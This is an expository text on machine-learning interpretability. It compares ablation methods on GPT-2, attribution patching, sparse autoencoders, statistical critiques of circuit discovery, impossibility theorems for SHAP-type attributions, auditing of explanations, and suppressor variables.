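Zero ablation sets the part to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average value. Resampling ablation replaces the part's value with its value on another randomly chosen input, much as permutation importance does for a feature.

Suppose a neuron's value has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the next layer adds this value and a constant of −5 to the output. The neuron carries almost no information about the input, but under squared loss, zero ablation gives it an importance of 5² + 0.1² = 25.01 because it shifts every output by about 5. Mean ablation gives it an importance of 0.01.

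The other methods can go wrong too:

| Part and its use | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value near 5, added to the output | 25.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Value 1 or −1 with equal chance, squared to give the output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two copies of a fair coin (0 or 1), where the output is the larger copy | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, the output is always 1, so the sign of the part's value doesn't matter. But replacing the value with its mean, 0, which the part never takes, changes the output to 0. In the last row, the other copy is enough to produce the right output, but resampling causes an error whenever the coin is 0 and the replacement is 1.

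Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f_a(X), f(X))]

No replacement drawn independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than a*. Every value a that might be drawn has an expected loss at least as high as that of a*, so the average over the draws does too.

Li and Janson use this result to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the current input. Spoofing is harm from false information, such as when the replacement makes the network treat one input as another or creates a combination of values that never occurred in training. The constant a* contains no information about the input, so using it deletes as much information as any other replacement that is independent of the input. If another such replacement gives a higher loss, the excess must come from spoofing.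 Some spoofing may remain even with a*, since a part may have no neutral value.

Optimal ablation uses the best constant, a*, but does not retrain the rest of the network, so it does not measure LOCO importance, which allows retraining. Under predictor A, replacing X1 with its best constant, 0, raises the risk on Y by 1. This increase is between the LOCO importance of 0.36 and the PFI of 2.

### How much the replacement matters in practice

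Li and Janson compared the methods on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 other blocks in turn. For optimal ablation, they found the constants by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The average importance was 0.0035 under optimal ablation, compared with 0.0584 under zero ablation, 0.0405 under mean ablation and 0.0559 under resampling. For the median part, the score under optimal ablation was 11% of the score under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling.

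They also compared the rankings with those from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. This avoids most conflicts with the rest of the sentence, but someone has to design suitable pairs of sentences for each task. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation is only another measure of importance, so this agreement does not prove that the optimal ablation scores are right.

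Researchers also use ablation to find circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce the network's behaviour on a task when everything else is ablated. With 1,000 connections, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than those under mean ablation and 88% lower than those under resampling. The proof predicts lower loss, so this result is weak evidence for the method. Comparing these circuits with ones that earlier researchers found by hand is more informative. On the names task, the best circuit of the same size under optimal ablation improved on the hand-made one by 29%. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-made circuit. If the hand-made circuit contains the important parts, the older methods were mostly measuring spoofing.

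Because the constant depends on the task, optimal ablation can miss a neuron that the network needs. Suppose the neuron with values near 5 is near 0 on all other text, and later layers use it to recognise sentences with two names. Optimal ablation gives it almost no importance because it hardly varies within the task, although the network might fail at the task without it. Zero ablation would detect that dependence. Li and Janson also acknowledge that trained constants might activate mechanisms that the network does not normally use for the task.

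### Attribution patching

Ablating every part separately requires at least one run of the network per part and input. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If M is the output or loss of interest, and δ is the change in the part's value from a to its replacement, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which assumes that M changes linearly between the two values. *AtP* (2024) reports that computing it takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, however many parts the network has.

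Predictor B, (x1 + x2)/2, shows how badly the straight line can fit a loss. Replacing x2 with 0 raises the risk on Y by 0.15, but the first-order estimate averages −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The next term of the expansion is

½ · δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. It averages 0.25 here, and the two terms add up to exactly 0.15 because squared loss has no higher-order terms.

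If we measure the loss against the network's own output, the first-order estimate is zero for every part, because the loss is at its minimum when the network is intact. Analysts therefore usually apply the method to another quantity, such as the log-probability of the correct word. Like saliency, the estimate can still be zero for an influential part if the output is locally flat.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects of patching connections. Their accuracy depends strongly on the task. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The average error on the five parts with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

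Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature that mattered, so a correction based on it made the estimates worse. Adding the second-order term for the whole network reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. On the names task with GPT-2, the error fell from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when Zhang and Wang divided the change into five steps and corrected each one.

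The exception was Pythia-410M on the names task, where the change in activations was too large for a single expansion and the error rose from 22% to 47%. With five steps, the error fell to 18%. On factual recall tasks, errors of 32% to 64% remained even with five steps.

Attribution patching is more useful for choosing which parts to ablate than for replacing ablation. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so an analyst who checked only the top 20 by attribution patching would have missed it. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging an estimate as unreliable when its second-order term is large relative to its first-order term. At their recommended threshold, this flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

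### Loss recovered by a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that tries to split a layer's activity into more interpretable pieces. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs the layer's values on each input as a weighted sum of a few of them. To test the reconstruction, researchers substitute it for the original values and run the rest of the network:

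loss recovered = (loss with the layer ablated − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer ablated − original loss)

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm, and 0 means that it is no better than ablation.

The score depends on the choice of ablation. In the example of the neuron near 5, a reconstruction that always outputs 5 contains no information about the input and has a loss of 0.01. It recovers 99.96% of the loss if the baseline is zero ablation, and none if the baseline is mean ablation.

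Two dictionaries with different features can both get a perfect score, because the score depends only on the sum of the features. Suppose a layer has two values and represents a red circle as (1, 0), a blue square as (0, 1) and a red square as (1, 1). One dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "square". Another has a separate direction for each of the three objects. Both reconstruct the layer exactly, so both recover all of the loss.

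But suppose the output is the first value and the three objects are equally common. In the first dictionary, the feature (1, 0) is active for both red objects, so setting it to zero causes an expected squared loss of 2/3. In the second, it is active only for the red circle, so the loss is 1/3. If we preferred fewer active features, we would choose the dictionary of whole objects, which uses one feature per input, although "red" may be the more useful concept.

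High scores on common quality measures also do not show that the features reflect what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the reconstruction and automated explanation scores were similar to those for trained models.

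*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses a trained language model and freezes part of the autoencoder at random values. In all 30 comparisons, fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the partly frozen ones. They were significantly better at predicting concepts from a single feature in 21 comparisons, and at changing the model's behaviour by editing features in 20. With only three training runs per version, the other comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

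### The statistical critique

Maxime Méloux and co-authors argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that explanations of networks need the same statistical treatment as other estimates. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found a response to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper defines the risk of an explanation e as

L(e) = E[D(q, S_e(q))]

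Here q is the true answer to a randomly chosen question about the network, such as what it would output if we set a neuron to 1. S_e(q) is the explanation's answer to the same question, and D measures the difference between the two answers. If several incompatible explanations have the lowest risk, we cannot use the data to identify one of them as correct.

The paper's example is a network that makes two copies, A and B, of a binary input and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly when B is set to 0, and a circuit with only B does the same when A is set to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, because both have one part. The answer becomes unique if the circuit must also predict the output when A or B is set to 1. Setting A to 1 always makes the network output 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Only the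 circuit with both parts matches the network in every case.

This ambiguity also occurs in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions such as exclusive-or, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate every candidate circuit. They found several circuits that reproduced the output without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. Their enumeration is convincing for these tiny networks, but it cannot show how common the problem is in large ones.

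Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the stability of circuit discovery by repeating it on random resamples of the data. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, a newer model with about a billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14.

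In GPT-2, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. Méloux and colleagues take this as evidence that importance is not a fixed property of a connection, but an expected loss is an average over inputs and can be well defined even when individual losses vary. With 100 independent inputs, the standard error of that average would be only 5% of the mean. The gradient estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. When a cutoff determines which connections are included, small errors can produce different circuits.

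The choice of method also changed the circuits. On the names task in one of the Llama models, two versions of attribution patching found circuits of 6 and 9 connections that shared only one connection. All the circuits in that comparison disagreed with the full network on at least 69% of inputs, so the result shows that the methods were unreliable there, but not that the network has several equally good explanations.

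*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating an analysis on networks with random weights. If T is the score on the trained network and we analyse N random ones, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (N + 1)

The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a layer's values. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, but none significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. Randomised layers preserve much of the information in the words, so a probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. These results do not show that ablation scores fail the same test, because ablation measures what the network uses rather than what someone could read from a layer.

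### The case for ablation as an intervention

In the running example, we could not tell from the joint distribution whether changing X2 would change Y. Ablation avoids this limit of observational data because a researcher can set a neuron inside a network to any value, keep the input fixed and observe the output, so no hidden common cause can distort the result. The *Dead Salmons* paper accepts that the effect of a part has a unique value once the network, the inputs and the intervention are specified. It disputes the further claim that a part with a large effect is where the network carries out the task.

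On this view, zero and optimal ablation are both correct, even though they disagree. Moving the neuron's value from about 5 to 0 changes the output by about 5, which matters to an engineer who plans to remove the neuron. But the resulting 25.01 does not measure how much information the neuron carries.

Ablating a neuron in an untrained network changes the network's output if that output depends on the neuron, so Δ is positive when we measure loss against the network's original output. A positive Δ therefore does not show that training gave the neuron a function. Measuring loss against the true outcomes makes this mistake less likely, because an untrained network has little accuracy to lose.

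As with LOCO, redundancy remains a problem even when every measurement is exact. In the network with two copies of a fair coin, optimal ablation gives each copy an importance of 0, but ablating both gives 0.25 under squared loss. Testing pairs would reveal this, but the 156 parts of GPT-2 small that Li and Janson ablated form 12,090 pairs, and testing them all would still miss a function with three redundant copies.

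## What attribution scores cannot reveal about a model

A user can't always tell from an attribution score whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. Suppose a model has one input, x, and the explanation compares the output at x = 0 with the average output over a baseline, the uniform distribution between −1 and 1. SHAP scores sum to the difference between these two numbers, and so do Integrated Gradients averaged over the baseline. For both f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, the two numbers are 0, so x scores 0 in each model, even though raising x raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second.

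The score of 0 is correct as a comparison with the average output. It just doesn't answer her question.

### A theorem about the worst case

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen at any input, not only at the centre of the baseline. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
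- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one its own function would get as a one-feature model.

SHAP with marginal removal has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for suitably smooth models. SHAP with conditional removal lacks the second, because correlated features affect each other's scores, as they did for predictor B. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

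The user asks how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value and the others stay fixed. She has two candidate answers, say "rises" and "falls", and a rule that turns the scores into a choice between them, possibly with some randomness. Take "rises" as the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of accepting "rises" over all models whose output does rise. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting "rises" over all models whose output falls. The theorem states that

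specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ, so random guessing already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user asks about. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to contain functions that behave as we choose inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Large ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, meet the second condition.

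The one-feature case shows how the proof works. Let δ be 0.2, and let the model equal x up to 0.2 and continue from there with slope s. Its average output over the baseline is 0.16(s − 1), so its score at 0 is 0.16(1 − s). A slope of −5.25 gives a score of 1 and a slope of 7.25 gives a score of −1, although the two models are identical within 0.2 of 0. The model with slope 7.25 increases everywhere, but its score is negative because its output at 0 is below its average output.

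We can do the same with a model that falls near 0. So for any score, some rising model and some falling model both have that score. If the user's rule rejects with probability r when it receives that score, its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity is at most r, which proves the theorem. Extra features do not help the user, because both models can ignore them, and they then score 0.

Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over every model in the class, so one misleading pair of models is enough to prove the result. The theorem does not establish how common such models are. Bilodeau and colleagues note that there are uncountably many, but an uncountable set of models can still have probability zero.

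The theorem does not cover risk-based scores, but these scores do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If the running example had Y = −X1 + noise and the predictor were −x1, every LOCO, permutation and SAGE value would stay the same.

A gradient distinguishes x from −x and needs no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient always separates models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not. As printed, their proposition fixes the size of the change before the model is chosen, which makes it false for the class of all differentiable models. For any fixed size, some model is flat at the current value and rises steeply just beyond it. The test works if there is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

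### How often the scores mislead

Trained networks are not worst cases, so the theorem alone does not show that SHAP misleads people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over models. In one simple class, the model is a·xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the slope at x = 1 have different signs with a probability between 25% and 50%.

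The slope at 1 is na − 1. If the baseline has mean 0, the score is a(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1. The slope and the score have opposite signs when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]). The result assumes E[Xⁿ] is between 1/2 and 1, so this interval always includes the values from 1/2 to 2, and a falls in that range with probability 29%.

The proof assumes that the baseline has mean 0, but the statement of the result omits this condition. If the baseline is the single value 0.9 and n is 2, the signs differ only about 1% of the time. The score then compares the case with a very similar one, so it behaves much like a slope.

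Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, with different random seeds, on each of five tabular datasets (on subjects such as wine and credit approval) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. In one task, they tested whether the score could predict if the output was higher on average after increasing the feature than after decreasing it. In the other, they tested whether it could identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

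SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular data, but no method did so on the images. Ranges from 1% to 50% gave similar results.

Part of the poor result for direction probably comes from the experiment's rule, which was to predict a rise whenever a score exceeded some threshold. In a linear model, a feature with weight w has the SHAP score w(x − mean), which is negative when w is positive and x is below the mean. If the feature has a symmetric distribution, the rule would do no better than chance on such a model. A user who knows x and the mean could divide the score by their difference and recover w exactly.

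Another of the paper's findings fits this explanation. On tabular data, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a zero baseline, which was the mean of each feature, than with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum. With the minimum as the baseline, x minus the baseline is never negative, so the score has the right sign for a linear model.

Gradients do not have this problem, so their failure on images is better evidence that the networks themselves were hard to summarise. But that evidence concerns single pixels, and few users need to know what one pixel does.

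### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs chosen to find that out. For example, to learn whether 5,000 more in annual income would raise an applicant's predicted chance of getting a loan, we only have to change the income and run the model again.

It takes more work to establish that the model ignores a feature over a whole range of values. Suppose the output is either 0 throughout a range of length δ or reaches at least ε somewhere in it, and that the slope never exceeds L. We draw n values at random from the range, run the model on each, and conclude that it uses the feature if any output is positive. This procedure never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

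1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the output reaches ε at some point, it stays positive for a distance of at least ε/L on either side. Each random value therefore has a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ) of landing where the output is positive.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model are enough for a sensitivity above 90%. The formula assumes that the peak is not near the end of the range. If the peak is at the end, half of the positive stretch lies outside the range, and we need 11 runs.

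Checking many features jointly takes many more runs, because the probability of landing in the positive region shrinks exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 runs, or about 22 million if the peak is in a corner of the ten-dimensional range. They also prove that in the worst case no querying strategy can avoid exponential growth.

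Attribution scores also take a lot of computation. For tabular data, the SHAP estimates in the paper used 100 baseline cases and 500 sampled subsets of features, which can require up to 50,000 evaluations to explain one case. Limiting the slope would not ensure that the scores distinguish between different models, since x and −x both have slopes of size 1 and the same score at 0.

Direct querying requires a value for L, which is hard to establish for a large network. It also requires access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant does not have.

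### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

An applicant who receives only a decision and its explanation might still hope to learn something about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation narrows down which functions the model could be. They start with a class of functions known to contain the model and keep those that make the observed prediction for the case. From these, they keep the ones that would also have produced the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second step leaves a less complex set of functions than the first.

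Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Each of n random inputs gets a label of 1 or −1 by coin toss, and we choose the function whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the expected average of label times output for that function. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, it is 0 if the set contains a single function and 1 if the set can fit any labels.

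Ruling out a few functions is not enough to reduce a model class's ability to fit random labels. For example, a decision tree is flat except at its splits, so a zero gradient rules out only the trees that split exactly at the current input. The remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full class can.

For a linear model, a prediction and a gradient identify the whole function, so the complexity drops to 0. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is not informative, because we can bend any function that fits the random labels in a tiny neighbourhood of the current input until its gradient at that input matches the explanation. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside that neighbourhood, so the fit does not change.

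SHAP is harder to analyse because it uses the model's behaviour far from the input being explained. With marginal removal, however, SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. If the features are continuous, random inputs almost never share a value with it. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any labels on these random inputs and still match the required SHAP scores.

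| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient has limited size and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP with marginal removal | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Anchor: a rule, with the share of matching cases that get the same decision | A decision tree of any depth, when the share is below 100% | The depth has a known limit, or the share is exactly 100% |
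| Counterfactual: an input that gets a different decision | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The depth has a known limit, or no closer input gets a different decision |

For trees of limited depth, the results also require n to be large enough.

These explanations can be informative even without such conditions, so Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from them. An applicant with a predicted repayment probability of 0.3 and SHAP scores that sum to −0.5 can calculate that the model's average prediction is 0.8. An anchor might show that 99% of applicants with an income above 50,000 get a loan, which most people would consider informative. The paper's definition doesn't count this as informative, because a deep tree can place any n sampled applicants among the other 1%. The same rule would count as informative if the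 share were 100%.

The theorems show only that, if the model could be arbitrarily complex, the explanation does not rule out any pattern of decisions on a finite random sample of other cases.

If we know a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, we can work out how far from the input an explanation holds. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the output at distance t lies within βt²/2 of the tangent line. With a slope of 1 and β = 2, the predicted rise over a distance of 0.1 is 0.1, give or take 0.01. Over a distance of 1, the possible error is as large as the predicted rise, so the output may not rise at all. Günther and colleagues accept that their definition only detects whether an explanation is informative, not how much information it provides.

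Training can sometimes produce models that meet such conditions. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, whose gradients change slowly. Alternatively, whoever provides the explanation can state a radius around the case and a limit on how quickly the explanation changes within it. This makes a gradient explanation informative for models with gradients of limited size. The stated limit needs evidence, because *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient-based and Shapley-based explanations often change substantially under small, ordinary disturbances.

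### Checking explanations without access to the model

A company that wants to appear fair also has a reason to invent its explanations. Applicants could check for this by pooling the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases such an audit needs.

One approach treats an explanation as a region around a case together with a simple classifier that should match the model in that region. For example, an anchor specifies a box and a constant decision, while a gradient implies a small ball and a linear classifier. SHAP scores do not fit this format because they specify neither a region nor a classifier.

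An explanation fails if its classifier disagrees with the model on at least a chosen share of the population inside its region. The auditor sees n random cases, each with its decision and explanation, and estimates what proportion of explanations fail. The number of cases she needs depends mainly on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

Unless n is roughly as large as 1/λ, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3. The exact bound also depends on how much error the auditor tolerates. One method matches this bound, succeeding with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on λ. If each region contains one person in a million, a sample of 10,000 applicants has an average of 0.01 other applicants per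 region, so the auditor usually has nobody to compare the explanation with.

Regions can become this small even for simple models. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball either differs from the model on at least 1/6 of the cases in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable on tabular data with few features.

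An audit becomes feasible when the regions are larger or the auditor has access to the model. If she can draw realistic inputs from a region and run the model on them, the number of inputs she needs no longer depends on λ. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 inputs are enough to estimate one explanation's disagreement rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg caution that an explanation can match the model in its region and still mislead people in other ways.

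### Explanations fitted to real cases

Small regions also make it harder for some methods to construct explanations. LIME can generate as many artificial inputs as it needs around a case, but methods such as MAPLE fit each local explanation to real cases nearby, so they can overfit. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on this error.

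They take a real case x and a nearby point x′, and compare the model's output at x with what the explanation for x′ predicts there. The average squared difference is the "mirrored neighbourhood fidelity", for which lower values are better despite the name. The usual measure tests explanations on perturbed inputs, which may be unrealistic, whereas this one tests them on real cases. With high probability,

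error on new cases ≤ error on the m fitting cases + O(ρ · C · ln m)

where C is the Rademacher complexity of the local models and typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and √m if none of them overlap, in which case the bound is useless.

In a simple setting where each neighbourhood contains a share s of the population, ρ is 1/√s. Apart from the logarithm, the last term is then proportional to 1/√(sm), where sm is the expected number of fitting cases in each neighbourhood. The guarantee therefore requires enough real cases near each explanation, as an audit does. Wider neighbourhoods contain more cases, but a simple function may fit the model less well across them.

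Li and colleagues prove a similar bound on the model's own test error, using its training error, the fidelity of its explanations and the same overlap term. A model that simple functions approximate well over wide neighbourhoods therefore has a better guarantee of performing well on new data. This further supports the reply that trained models need not be worst cases, but only for models with this property.

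On several tabular datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths for which ρ grew only like m^0.2 while the explanations still fitted well. The gap between error on the fitting cases and error on new cases usually shrank as the neighbourhoods widened, as the bound predicts. For images, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The bound also applies only to the average over all explanations, so any particular one may still be poor.

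### Uses that need less

Many people who use attributions want an account of one decision, not a way to predict how the model behaves elsewhere. Günther and colleagues reply that SHAP and similar methods calculate their explanations from the model's behaviour at other inputs, so a good explanation should reveal something about that behaviour. They also doubt that anyone can judge an explanation method formally if each explanation concerns only one decision.

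This is a reasonable standard for comparing methods, but some uses do not require it. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, marginal SHAP gives each feature a score equal to its function's value minus that function's average. This holds even when the functions are deep trees, for which Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative. A loan officer who sees an unusually large negative score for income can check the income for a typing error without knowing how the model treats other applicants.

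An attribution score alone cannot show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. The impossibility theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or does not, and the proof requires a feature with more than a few values. But the inference can still fail. If there are two criteria, and the first helps when the second applies but does equal harm when the second does not, the first has a Shapley value of zero.

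An engineer with 202 inputs and access to the model can use attributions to decide which inputs to vary first, then measure their effects directly. She would waste only a few runs on an input with a misleadingly high score, but she could miss an important input whose score is misleadingly low, so she should also vary some low-scoring inputs, chosen at random.

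## Claims about association, cause and use that importance scores do not support

Analysts usually compute importance scores to support a claim about something other than the scores. A researcher who trains a model to predict a disease may conclude from the scores that a protein is associated with the disease, or that a drug against the protein might help. An auditor may conclude that a lending model does not base its decisions on age and is therefore fair. Each claim needs an assumption that the scores do not test.

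### Important features that are unrelated to the outcome

An important feature need not be associated with the outcome. The clearest exceptions are suppressor variables, which improve a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example. Let Y and X2 be independent, here with standard normal distributions, and let

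X1 = Y − X2

This is the earlier example of a noisy measurement with the sign of the noise reversed. The predictor x1 + x2 equals Y exactly, so its risk is 0. X2 is independent of Y and therefore of the predictor's output. But without X2, the best prediction is x1/2, which has a risk of 0.5.

Haufe and colleagues suggest age and blood pressure as a realistic example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model still needs age to separate high readings from normal ones.

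| Score | X1 | X2 | What a nonzero score implies | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-covariate-in | 0.5 | 0 | Y depends on the feature on its own | Optimal models |
| PFI | 4 | 2 | Y depends on the feature on its own | The feature is independent of the others given Y |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 | Y depends on the feature given all the others | Optimal models |
| CFI | 2 | 1 | Y depends on the feature given all the others | Correct conditional draws |
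| SAGE, conditional removal | 0.75 | 0.25 | Y depends on the feature given some subset of the others | Optimal model |

The implications and assumptions come from Ewald and colleagues, whose results for optimal models cover squared loss and negative log-likelihood. Only leave-one-covariate-in gives X2 a score of 0. The ranking also does not identify the suppressor. If X1 were Y − 10·X2, the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) scores would be nearly equal, at 1 for X1 and 0.99 for X2.

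A nonzero PFI implies that a feature is associated with Y if the feature is independent of the other features given Y. Under this assumption, a feature that is independent of Y is also independent of Y and the other features together, so shuffling it leaves the joint distribution unchanged and its PFI is 0. The assumption is strong, and it fails in the suppressor example because X1 determines X2 once Y is known. It is not enough for the features to be independent of each other. In the exclusive-or example, a perfect predictor has a PFI of 0.5 for both coins, although neither is associated with Y on its own.

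If the claim concerns a feature on its own, a direct test of its association with Y is simpler and needs no model. Ewald and colleagues consider such tests particularly appropriate here.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want methods to have the statistical association property, which means that a method gives a feature a nonzero score only if that feature on its own is associated with Y. For estimated scores, "nonzero" means significantly different from zero. The property places no condition on scores of zero, so a useless method that always returns 0 has it.

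Many popular methods do not. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the scores in a classification problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. Together with earlier work by Kindermans and colleagues, their results show that the following methods lack the property:

- gradients and Integrated Gradients
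- LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass a prediction backwards through a network's layers
- LIME
- Shapley values, including SHAP with marginal or conditional removal
- permutation importance and pixel flipping, which deletes inputs and measures the loss of accuracy
- partial dependence plots
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that changes the decision

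LOCO and conditional SAGE are not on the list, but the values in the table show that they lack the property too.

Most of the derivations are short because the best decision rule is linear, and many of the methods return that rule's weights or multiples of them. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The printed formula for Integrated Gradients wrongly contains squares of the inputs, but the suppressor's score is still nonzero unless the suppressor's value equals the baseline.

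The problem also appeared with more features. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on synthetic images where they knew which pixels were related to the class. Most of the methods they tested could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all use the distribution of the data. For example, Pattern scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2 in the example above. FIRM computes the average prediction for each value of the feature and takes the standard deviation of those averages.

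Marginal SAGE also gives X2 a score of 0, but because its effects on the risk cancel. If we reveal X2 first, the prediction is x2 and the risk rises from 1 to 2. If we reveal X2 after X1, the risk falls from 1 to 0. The reductions in risk are therefore −1 and 1, which average to 0. More generally, for the best linear predictor under squared loss, a feature's marginal SAGE value is its weight times its covariance with Y, so any suppressor that is independent of Y scores 0.

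The property is a drawback when features interact, because a method that has it must give both exclusive-or coins a score of 0. Haufe and colleagues mention diseases that depend on combinations of unknown genetic factors as a case where explanations could help scientists. They also call the property necessary for scientific discovery, but a method with it would miss a combination of this kind. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study interactions.

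### Whether a score describes the model or the data

Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors cast doubt on the idea of a model "basing its decision" on a feature. In their example, the phrase has two meanings. If we raise x2 by 1 in the input without changing x1, the prediction rises by 1. But if we raise X2 by 1 in the world, X1 falls by 1, so the prediction stays the same.

A score meant to describe the predictor's formula should assign importance to X2, because the risk would rise by 2 (the PFI of X2) if a faulty instrument returned random values for X2.

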